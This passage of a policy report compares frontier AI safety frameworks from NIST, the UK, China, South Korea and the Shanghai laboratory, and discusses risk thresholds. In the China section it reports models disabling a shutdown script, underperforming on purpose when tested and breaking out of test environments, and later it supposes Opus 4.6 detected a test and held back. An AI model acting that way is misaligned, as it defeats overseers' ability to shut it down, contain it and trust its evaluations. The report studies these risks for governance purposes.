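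The frontier version specifies an ability, a kind of user, a baseline, a tester, a consequence and a deadline, all of which NIST's text leaves to the developer.

Writing such a rule would also draw NIST into arguments it has so far avoided. Suppose evaluators give 50 novices the model and another 50 only the internet, with a harmless organism standing in for the pathogen. Nine people in the first group succeed and five in the second. The success rate with the model is 1.8 times as high, just under the threshold, which one more success would have reached. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.65 to 5, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference or making success several times more likely.

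Because of the words "cannot rule that out," the developer has to withhold the model. Without them, the developer could release it on the same evidence. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its quick biology tests. An agency would have to choose who bears the burden of an unclear result and defend that choice against companies that stand to lose money by it.

### The Generative AI Profile

NIST adapts its general frameworks to particular technologies through documents called profiles. The *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), published in July 2024, covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions to address them. One risk is access to information or abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Others include confidently worded false statements, harmful bias, breaches of privacy and damage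 to the environment.

Several of the actions would fit in a company safety policy. Under Govern 1.3, NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds and reviewing them when deciding whether to deploy. Before building a highly capable model, a developer should have a plan for testing it periodically for weapons-related and offensive cyber abilities, and a policy for responding to the results. The developer should also have a plan for halting development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable.

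These actions are structured like if-then commitments, but the developer chooses both the condition and the response. They are also listed with about 200 others, many of which concern ordinary business uses, and NIST does not identify them as the ones a frontier developer must take. Loss of control, one of the EU Code's four mandatory risks, is not among NIST's twelve.

### The drafts on misuse

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, or AI 800-1, is the closest NIST has come to a frontier framework. A dual-use foundation model here is a general-purpose model powerful enough to endanger public safety or national security. The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The guidance has seven objectives.

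| Objective | What the developer should do | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate misuse | Work out who might misuse the model and how, and estimate its abilities before building it | Which threats to consider |
| 2. Plan for the risk | Define an unacceptable level of misuse risk and plan how to stay below it | The level |
| 3. Prevent theft | Assess the risk that someone steals the model, and protect it accordingly | How strong the protection must be |
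| 4. Measure the risk | Test for dangerous abilities and have people try to defeat the safeguards | Which results are alarming |
| 5. Manage the risk before release | Put safeguards in place that match the risk | When the safeguards are good enough |
| 6. Respond after release | Look for misuse and act on what it finds | When to restrict or withdraw the model |
| 7. Be open about the risk | Publish how it assesses and manages misuse | How much detail to give |

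A developer that followed all of the draft's seven objectives would do much of what the EU Code requires for misuse. Unlike the earlier NIST texts, the draft connects a forecast of the model's abilities to a limit, a test and a decision about release. The second draft added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, and it placed more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people could do without it.

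To turn the draft into a government framework for misuse, NIST would mainly have to specify the level in objective 2 and which results in objective 4 would be alarming. It would also need someone to receive the developer's report. The other steps could stay largely as they are.

However, the draft's subject is narrower than the Code's. It deals with people who use a model to do harm, and largely leaves out models that act against their own developer's wishes. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) filled part of this gap with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents that may take actions nobody instructed. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include starting or resuming a training run only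 when the company's leadership is satisfied with the risk. The agencies wrote the document for frontier developers, but like the draft, it lets the company decide what is tolerable.

### The Cyber AI Profile

In December 2025, NIST released a draft of IR 8596, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. The guidance is for organisations in general and is built around three tasks: securing the AI systems an organisation uses, using AI to defend its networks, and withstanding attacks that use AI.

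The profile's third task comes closest to addressing a frontier risk, but from the potential victim's perspective. If a new model can break into a company's network by itself, the profile would help the company prepare. A frontier framework would also tell the developer when to restrict or withhold the model. The first task overlaps with protecting model weights, although a business that installs a chatbot doesn't have the same things to protect as a laboratory whose files a foreign government wants to steal.

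NIST held three online working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026. It now calls the document the Cyber SI Profile (SI stands for "super intelligence") because of a presidential order described below. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the agency as reviewing comments.

By the end of 2026, the documents stood as follows:

| Document | Latest known version | Status |
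|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Version 1.0, January 2023 | Available, with a revision in progress |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | July 2024 | Final, with no known replacement |
| Misuse guidance (AI 800-1) | Second draft, January 2025 | No known final version |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Initial preliminary draft, December 2025 | Comments under review, with a public draft still to come |
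| Incident practices | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Published |

None of them binds an AI developer by itself.

### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley have already tried adding frontier content to NIST's structure. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, first published in 2023) keeps NIST's functions and numbered subcategories and adds guidance under them for developers of large general-purpose models.

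NIST's version of Map 1.5 only calls for organisations to record their risk tolerance, while the profile uses it to set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. Under Map 5.1, developers consider whether the model could contribute to severe or catastrophic harm. Measure 1.1 covers red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and Manage 1.1 covers decisions about whether to proceed. The profile marks such steps as high priorities so that developers with limited time know where to begin.

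This is good evidence that NIST would not need a new structure. A government profile could keep the vocabulary companies already use and add stricter content where frontier models need it. An organisation with an existing NIST programme could then extend it instead of running a second one.

The Berkeley profile is weaker evidence that NIST could agree on the content. University researchers can recommend strict thresholds without persuading the firms that would have to meet them, or a White House that wants those firms to grow. The profile is also voluntary, and developers applying it still have to turn much of its guidance into their own tests and numbers.

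### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The second draft of AI 800-1 came out five days before Donald Trump returned to office. On his first day, he revoked the Biden order on AI under which NIST had written both AI 800-1 and the Generative AI Profile. NIST has since published other documents in the same series, including AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models, and AI 800-4, a review of current practices and challenges in monitoring. These may help people test models better, but neither covers what a developer should do when a test goes badly.

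In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the US AI Safety Institute with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. FedScoop saw a turn away from the word "safety" and towards rapid development, but expected the body's main role to stay largely the same. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission with support from both parties.

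The list of duties mostly supports them. CAISI was to help write guidelines, make voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluate models for risks to national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to examine foreign systems for hidden vulnerabilities.

CAISI is the American body best placed to write a framework like the EU Code, but it may also have to argue against the Code. According to the Commerce Department, CAISI would represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and the Code applies to American developers. CAISI could fill both roles consistently, for example by preferring a lighter text, but it would have less reason to borrow the Code's stricter parts.

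In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House then told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the main framework. The plan listed this under protecting free speech and American values, which reflects the administration's view that earlier AI policy had pushed developers towards particular political opinions. NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028. In August 2026, the notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) in the online edition still described the revision as in progress, and no new version is known to have followed.

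These deletions would leave most of the framework intact. They would clearly affect Govern 3, which covers diversity and inclusion in the teams that manage risk, and part of Map 1.2, which mentions demographic diversity. They might also affect Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. Map 1.5 and Measure 2.6 contain none of the listed subjects. The Generative AI Profile could lose more if NIST applies the instruction there, because harmful bias and the spread of false information are two of the main risks it covers.

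In May 2026, NIST also renamed the consortium of companies, universities and other groups that had advised the AI Safety Institute. The original working groups had covered subjects such as red-teaming, dangerous capabilities, and safety and security. NIST said the new agenda would focus on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI. Some of the old subjects soon returned. By October, members of a Task Group 8 on agent capabilities, monitoring and containment had commented on the new incident response practices, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

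On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the consortium became the NIST SI Consortium. The center's duties remain close to those of June 2025, including the one about foreign regulation, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

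The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* reports the White House's argument that the technology's abilities "far exceed what was envisioned" when the old term came into use. Trump objected that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Critics in the article reply that the new term exaggerates what present systems can do. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people.

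The wording matters for a framework because the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so a government text on "super intelligence" may apply to a simple prediction tool. Space.com's *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* adds that agencies must not acknowledge the change in their communications with the public. A foreign developer could easily mistake a general document for one about the most advanced models. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that the order also gave officials 60 days to work on a possible new definition, which could change the scope of future texts again.

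### How exposed an agency framework is

NIST's experience shows that a new administration can quickly change an agency's name, priorities and list of acceptable subjects, but that technical work on frontier risks can survive the change. Testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers continued as the AI Safety Institute became CAISI and then CAISSI, probably because both parties see those dangers as national security matters. In October 2026, the administration that had dropped the word "safety" published guidance on AI agents that escape their operators' control.

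The fate of AI 800-1 is more troubling, because efforts to address the risks it covers kept their political support. Politics may explain why NIST did not publish a final version, but so may a staff shortage. CIO Dive noted in 2025 that proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff had raised concerns about NIST's capacity. The field had also advanced since the draft was written, and NIST may have judged that better evaluation methods should come first. Whatever the cause, an administration that dislikes a draft can leave it unfinished instead of rewriting it.

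The AI Risk Management Framework has some legal protection because Congress directed NIST to produce it, and it has outlasted a change of president. NIST's *Super intelligence* page, which dates from 2017 and has since taken that name, still lists the framework under its original title. The executive branch created the AI Safety Institute by its own decision, so a later commerce secretary could reshape it with an announcement. But the law left most of the framework's content to NIST, so it did not stop the White House from ordering changes to the text.

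If elected governments should decide how much risk the public bears, a new government must be able to make a different choice, so a government-written framework will be somewhat exposed to politics. But political instructions can change the test methods and definitions in NIST's documents as easily as the level of acceptable risk. Developers would then face new technical requirements for reasons unrelated to new evidence about their models.

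More instructions may follow. In October 2026, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with 120 days to recommend a federal approach to advanced AI. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, according to TechRadar. NIST is also considering new resources to help model developers prepare for AI incidents. It announced this in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants on how to handle such incidents. The bulletin does not mention thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

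## Government frameworks in the United Kingdom, China and South Korea

In October 2023, the British government described what a frontier safety policy should contain, nine months before NIST released its first draft guidance on misuse. China's official text, which has since come from a standards committee, is a broad catalogue of AI risks. South Korea has since passed a statute that sets duties for the largest models.

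### The United Kingdom's menu for companies

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) came out days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, when Anthropic's policy was about a month old. The government called it a potential menu for the few organisations at the cutting edge. It covers nine processes, from protecting model weights to labelling AI-generated material. One of them, responsible capability scaling, is a company safety policy in outline, with seven categories of practice:

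| Practice | What the government suggested |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess risks | Do this before development as well as before deployment, and include unlikely but severe harms |
| 2. Set risk thresholds in advance | Define the findings that would trigger action |
| 3. Commit to mitigations at each threshold | Proceed only with the safeguards in place, then assess the risk that remains |
| 4. Fit mitigations to the stage | Start with small or reversible releases, and treat publishing the weights as irreversible |
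| 5. Prepare to pause | Warn customers that they might lose access, and plan for it |
| 6. Share information | Tell governments and other AI companies how the company assesses and reduces risk |
| 7. Ensure accountability | Name the people responsible for key decisions, and let outsiders verify that the company follows its policy |

The advice on thresholds is the most demanding. The government advised companies to tie each threshold to specific observations, so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had reached it. Its example was a company that wants to avoid deploying a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. Evaluators could easily disagree about whether an increase is significant, so the company would still have to devise a test for that.

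The government thought the science of evaluation was too young to produce reliable tests for every risk, so it suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and any unexpected, worrying behaviour. It also suggested setting a lower threshold as a buffer, so that safeguards would be ready before a model reached the dangerous level.

The British text went further on reporting than the later EU Code. Before starting a training run, a developer would explain to the authorities why it was safe enough. The developer would inform them when a model reached a threshold, and again before deployment, after adding safeguards and reassessing the risk. Under the Code, the AI Office might not see a Model Report until the day of release.

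But the guidance was optional. The government wrote that it "should not be read as government policy that must be enacted". Companies could choose among the practices and set their own thresholds, preferably after consulting officials and other outsiders. The government relied on publicity instead of compulsion. In September 2023 the Technology Secretary asked leading developers to publish their policies, and they published them on the day the guidance appeared, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

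The guidance was supposed to be updated regularly, but no later edition is known. The UK government now labels the page that introduced the companies' policies as a publication of the 2022 to 2024 Conservative government. The ideas carried over to the 2024 Seoul summit, which the United Kingdom co-hosted. Companies agreed there that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds.

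The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legal requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a frontier AI bill by the autumn of 2026. The UK has strong technical expertise in its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with the developers' agreement, but no statute requires developers to act on the results.

### China's official framework

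National Technical Committee 260 (TC260) writes China's cybersecurity standards and has issued a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body and see growing concern in version 2.0 of the framework about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control.

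Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework replaced the previous version on 14 September 2026. The committee TC260 drafted it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It is therefore the official Chinese framework, although TC260 wrote it for AI in general, not just frontier models.

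TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three groups. Inherent risks, such as invented answers or tampered training data, come from the technology itself. Application risks arise when people use it, and derivative risks are the wider effects on society, up to AI escaping human control. The committee lists countermeasures for each group, then gives guidelines for people who develop models and for those who build, run or use applications.

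TC260's list is far wider than the EU Code's four mandatory risks, and some of its entries are political. TC260 counts export controls by "individual countries" as an inherent safety risk, because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, notes that the list also includes threats to ideological security and cultural diversity. The White House intervened similarly when it instructed NIST to remove the subjects of diversity and climate change, although China added subjects rather than removing them.

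The framework covers dangers specific to the most advanced models. TC260 cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. A separate appendix now covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to OhmyNews, the appendix recommends that each agent have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, that a person approve high-risk actions, and that the operator withdraw an agent's credentials when retiring it.

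TC260 grades risks instead of setting capability thresholds like those in company policies. The grade depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, and the response should match the grade. OhmyNews counts five grades. The same model could have a low grade in a translation app and a high one in a power station. Such grades can help an operator decide how closely to supervise a system, but they are less helpful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the developer may not know where people will use it, especially if anyone can download the weights.

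TC260 calls for timely measures against risks to human survival. It also lists shared rules for dealing with catastrophic AI risks as a topic for study, which suggests that the committee does not consider them settled.

Version 3.0 is guidance, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal, but it may still matter in practice. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described it as a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, and said that following it could win customers' trust. A Chinese developer that needs the regulator's goodwill has more reason to follow such guidance than an American developer has to follow NIST's, because NIST has no power over the American developer.

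The newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* explains that China has so far put AI provisions into existing laws instead of passing a general AI law. The Cybersecurity Law revision it discusses created no new binding obligations for AI developers. New binding obligations may come first for agents. In a May 2026 policy, three Chinese government bodies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world.

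### The Shanghai framework

Concordia AI also co-wrote a second Chinese text with a confusingly similar name, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It wrote the first version in 2025 with Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that trains its own models. The laboratory is state-backed, but no regulator has adopted the framework, so it is closer to a template for company policies than to a government framework.

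This framework ties responses to thresholds. Developers analyse a risk by asking where the model will operate, who or what could cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. They then compare the model with a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks a level of danger the framework treats as intolerable.

| Zone | Position | Response |
|---|---|---|
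| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the lines | Strengthen the safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red | Beyond the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

Suppose a developer finds that its model can copy itself to another computer, but only with a person's help. The developer might treat this as a yellow-line result and keep the model off outside networks while it works on safeguards. If the model could copy itself unaided and resist removal, the developer might conclude that it had crossed the red line and would have to stop. The lines in this example are invented, but an if-then commitment follows the same sequence.

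The laboratory's first assessment of current models against the framework covered seven areas and found no model beyond a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models on biological and chemical risks. The update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, covers cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but not biological and chemical risks.

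These assessments show that a Chinese institution can write and apply a frontier framework with a halting rule. They are weak evidence about what would happen if a model crossed a red line, because the laboratory cannot make other developers stop and no one outside it can enforce the rule on the laboratory itself.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is the only one of the three countries with frontier safety duties in a statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of the act's stricter rules depend on how people use AI, and apply to ten "high-impact" areas such as health care, hiring, lending and nuclear power. Article 32, however, applies to very large systems whatever their use. OhmyNews describes Korea as regulating where AI is used, in contrast to the American focus on how powerful a model is. This fairly describes the law's main emphasis but leaves out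 Article 32.

Article 32 leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations of cumulative training compute. Under the decree, the duties apply only if a system is also technically advanced and poses a serious risk. The threshold is ten times the EU's, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would normally fall under the European rules but not the Korean ones. A developer with efficient training methods could also build a very capable model without reaching the Korean threshold.

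A company above the line has three main duties:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- run a risk management system that monitors safety incidents and responds to them
- submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT

The Act requires the minister to publish more specific rules on how companies carry out these duties and report on them. The National Assembly set the basic obligations, but the ministry can revise the methods without a new law. Developers must reduce risks, but the Act does not specify how far, and Article 32 does not identify a dangerous ability or a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model.

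If the ministry finds that a company has breached Article 32, it can order the company to stop or correct the breach. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least one year before it imposes fines, so no company should be fined before late January 2027.

A fine of that size would hardly affect a firm that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The order matters more, because a company that defies it is openly breaking the law in a country where it wants to do business. But the ministry would have to show that the company's risk management was inadequate, with no fixed threshold for judging it.

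### Thresholds and consequences compared

| Text | Who sets the thresholds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| British guidance, 2023 | Each company | Nothing in law |
| China's official framework, version 3.0 | TC260 sets principles for grading risks, with no agreed rules yet for catastrophic ones | No direct penalty, though regulators may use the text to judge a company |
| Shanghai framework | The laboratory and Concordia AI | Nothing in law |
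| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The state sets the compute threshold, and the developer assesses the risk | An order to stop or correct the breach, then a small fine if the company ignores it |

South Korea's numerical threshold determines which developers have duties but doesn't specify which risks they may accept, so it is not a risk threshold. The Shanghai framework does call for a halt at a given level of danger, but no public authority backs it. China's planned standard for AI agents could set a measurable limit with legal force if its drafters specify what an agent must not be able to do and how developers must test for it.

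## Setting the level of risk that is unacceptable

None of the official texts described so far specifies how likely a disaster may be before a developer has to stop. A public body that wanted to set that limit itself would need a risk threshold, which differs from the capability thresholds in company policies.

### From a tolerable risk to a test of ability

A capability threshold describes what a model can do. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, stated as a likelihood and a severity. For example, a risk threshold might be that a model must not add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Evaluators can test a model for a capability, but they can only estimate the yearly chance of a disaster.

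*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for first deciding how much risk is tolerable, which is the risk threshold, and then deriving the capability threshold from it. Risk modellers would estimate how much harm a given capability would cause, considering who would use it and what else those people would need. The capability threshold would be set where the expected harm reaches the risk threshold. Developers would then rely mainly on the capability threshold when making release decisions, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to use directly. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk threshold.

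Company policies mostly set thresholds without first defining an unacceptable level of risk. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do but set no limit on the harm. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a risk threshold but gives no number.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Regulators of some older technologies do use numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, this is about three chances in a million each year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for an accident that damages the reactor core is a one-in-10,000 chance per reactor per year.

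Frontier AI has no established threshold for unacceptable risk. The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, accepts in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that risk thresholds offer the most direct link between risk and effects on society, but considers them hard to implement for now. Developers have an interest in that conclusion, but *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from researchers at GovAI, the OECD and Oxford, also found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

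At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute discussed the comparison with representatives of the two older industries, AI developers and the EU AI Office. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some participants pointed out that frontier models change constantly, have many uses and have produced little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started discussing thresholds for it.

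That reply is a good reason to start early, but it doesn't improve the estimates. Nuclear engineers could test pumps and valves one by one and combine the failure rates. Much of the risk from AI misuse depends on how many people want to cause a disaster, how skilled they are and how they react to safeguards, and nobody can measure those things that way. It may be easier to borrow the way other industries organise risk management. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, the think tank CFG looks for features common to risk management in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, rather than figures to copy.

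A limit on AI risk would need a unit, just as aviation uses the flight-hour and nuclear power uses the reactor-year. If an agency allowed each model an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the total risk with 30 models on the market could be 30 times higher. If it set one limit for the whole industry, it would have to divide the allowance among competitors.

### An early attempt to borrow the numbers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to apply such figures to AI while company policies were still new. Its *Responsible Scaling* compares Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, with the British guidance published the following month. At the time, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 1,000 people. From the literature on other industries, IAPS concluded that the maximum tolerable frequency of such events should be between one in 10,000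 and one in 10 billion per year. The levels that people would broadly accept were generally a hundred times lower.

IAPS tentatively suggested placing Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold in the range of maximum tolerances and its ASL-3 threshold in the broadly acceptable range. It thought Anthropic's actual thresholds probably allowed more risk than that. Its researchers wanted a government body such as NIST or the British technology department, or else an industry body, to turn risk thresholds into a common standard.

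Anthropic has since replaced that policy, so the assessment of it is out of date. The figures are still useful because they show how little other industries' limits help to settle what level of risk is unacceptable. The strictest maximum is a million times lower than the loosest, and an agency could cite precedents for almost any number in between.

IAPS also recommended measuring absolute risk instead of relative risk. If a model triples an attacker's chance of success, the added danger depends on how small that chance was and how many people try. Anthropic still measured a ratio in its later biology trials and treated a doubling as the warning sign.

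### A worked example

The following example is invented. Each year, 500 people attempt a mass-casualty attack, and each has a 2 in a million chance of success. A new model without safeguards raises that chance to 6 in a million. The expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.001 to 0.003 a year, so the model adds 0.002 a year, or one extra attack every 500 years. An agency has set the limit for extra attacks at 0.0001 a year, or one every 10,000 years. The developer's safeguards must therefore remove at least 95% of the added risk.

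Now suppose the estimate of added risk is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| | Ten times too high | Correct | Ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| True added risk per year | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| One extra successful attack every | 5,000 years | 500 years | 50 years |
| Share the safeguards must remove | 50% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Simulated attackers who must all fail | 5 | 59 | 598 |

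The last row shows how many independent attempts to defeat the safeguards must all fail for the agency to have 95% confidence in them. The calculation assumes that testers are as good as real attackers and that every attacker poses the same danger. Five attempts would take an afternoon, while 598 realistic ones would be a major project.

A developer could reasonably argue for the 50% requirement and a biosecurity group for 99.5%, even if both accept the agency's limit. Raising the limit tenfold would have the same effect on the required safeguards as lowering the estimate of added risk tenfold. An agency that sets the limit but leaves the estimate to the developer therefore controls only one of the two numbers that determine those safeguards.

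Experience would not settle the dispute either. The chance that a decade passes with no successful attack is 99% without the model and still 97% with the unprotected model. The agency would therefore learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether it had chosen well, whereas an aviation regulator gets evidence from millions of new flight-hours every year.

The limit is also hard to turn into a capability threshold that evaluators can test. If an allowance of 0.0001 is spread over 500 attempts, the model can raise each attacker's chance of success by at most 0.2 in a million, from 2 in a million to 2.2. The threshold should then be set where the model makes people 10% more likely to succeed. Suppose evaluators use a laboratory task that one person in ten completes without the model, and the model raises the success rate on this task by the same proportion. They would need roughly 15,000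 people in each group to detect the improvement reliably, compared with 50 in the invented trial of NIST's rewritten subcategories.

An agency that has to defend a number in court, or before legislators, would do better to defend its procedure too. It could publish how it chose its experts, how it combined their estimates and which end of the range it used. Requiring safeguards sufficient for the highest credible estimate would impose heavy costs on some developers for risks that turned out to be small, while using the middle of the range would leave the public bearing the risk that the experts were too optimistic. Participants at the Paris summit warned that a precise-looking probability can hide how much of a threshold is a value judgement.

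Even with a fixed limit, developers would still make other judgements. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) discusses how they decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without telling developers how to choose. This would help the AI Office question a developer's risk estimate, but the Office would still need its own view of how much risk is acceptable.

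### Common thresholds in three domains

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to turn developers' different thresholds into shared ones. It proposes minimum thresholds with a common way of measuring them, and companies could still set stricter ones.

For deliberate misuse, their method resembles the example above. They divide attacks into types and, for each type, multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They do this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. They then adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's servers counts as 1, and publishing the weights counts as 2, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. Access for vetted customers counts as a small fraction. That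 fraction is higher for the most sophisticated attackers because they can pose as legitimate users.

**Cyber offence.** The proposed floor uses a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. A developer would need stronger safeguards once its model completed the whole attack at least once, using a fixed set-up and a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. No model released before 2026 had done so. Two models released in April 2026 succeeded, GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10 (up from 3 of 10 in an earlier evaluation).

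OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, because version 2.2 had put off setting one and version 3.0 dropped the category. Its model's stronger result therefore triggered no requirements under the policy, and any precautions were voluntary. The common floor would have required both companies to act.

Anterola and colleagues require the statistical lower bound on the success rate to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the method they chose, a single success puts the lower bound above zero, so the chance of triggering the rule depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The paper calls for evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, and a government version would have to fix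 the same number for every company.

The dollar estimates are much weaker than the test. Anterola and colleagues start from roughly $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage and calculate that public access to a model at Mythos Preview's level would add $67.9 billion. To bring the added damage below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them. The researchers chose most of the inputs themselves and present the results as an illustration.

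By the same calculation, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other low-skill crime. A $1 billion limit would therefore rule out unrestricted public access to models well below the proposed floor. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders, which is probably most useful against this kind of crime. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge these problems and base the floor on the change from no completed attacks to some, which would hold even if the dollar figures were wrong.

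For biological weapons, all three leading developers define their lower threshold in similar terms, roughly as substantial help to people with limited expertise. Even so, Anterola and colleagues do not propose a floor. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of getting through each one. The best tests cover planning and some laboratory knowledge, but there is no agreed test for the physical stages, where most attempts would probably fail.

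Biosecurity experts also have almost no past sophisticated attacks to check their estimates against. Cyber researchers can use records of real breaches, but biosecurity experts have to judge how a hypothetical attacker would fare. Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. In them, Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have detected the test and given less help than it could.

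The lack of evidence on biological risk matters because this risk led developers to strengthen their safeguards in 2025. An agency asked to write a common threshold today would have the least evidence about the risk that has most influenced company policies.

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that fits what the three companies have already written, rather than one that depends on an estimate of harm. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months. Anthropic's April 2026 wording describes a doubling, with two years' progress in one. If "several months" means three, the two thresholds represent the same extra progress, because a year at double speed and three months at five times the speed each gain 12 months. Google DeepMind's text refers only to a substantial acceleration, which is compatible with either.

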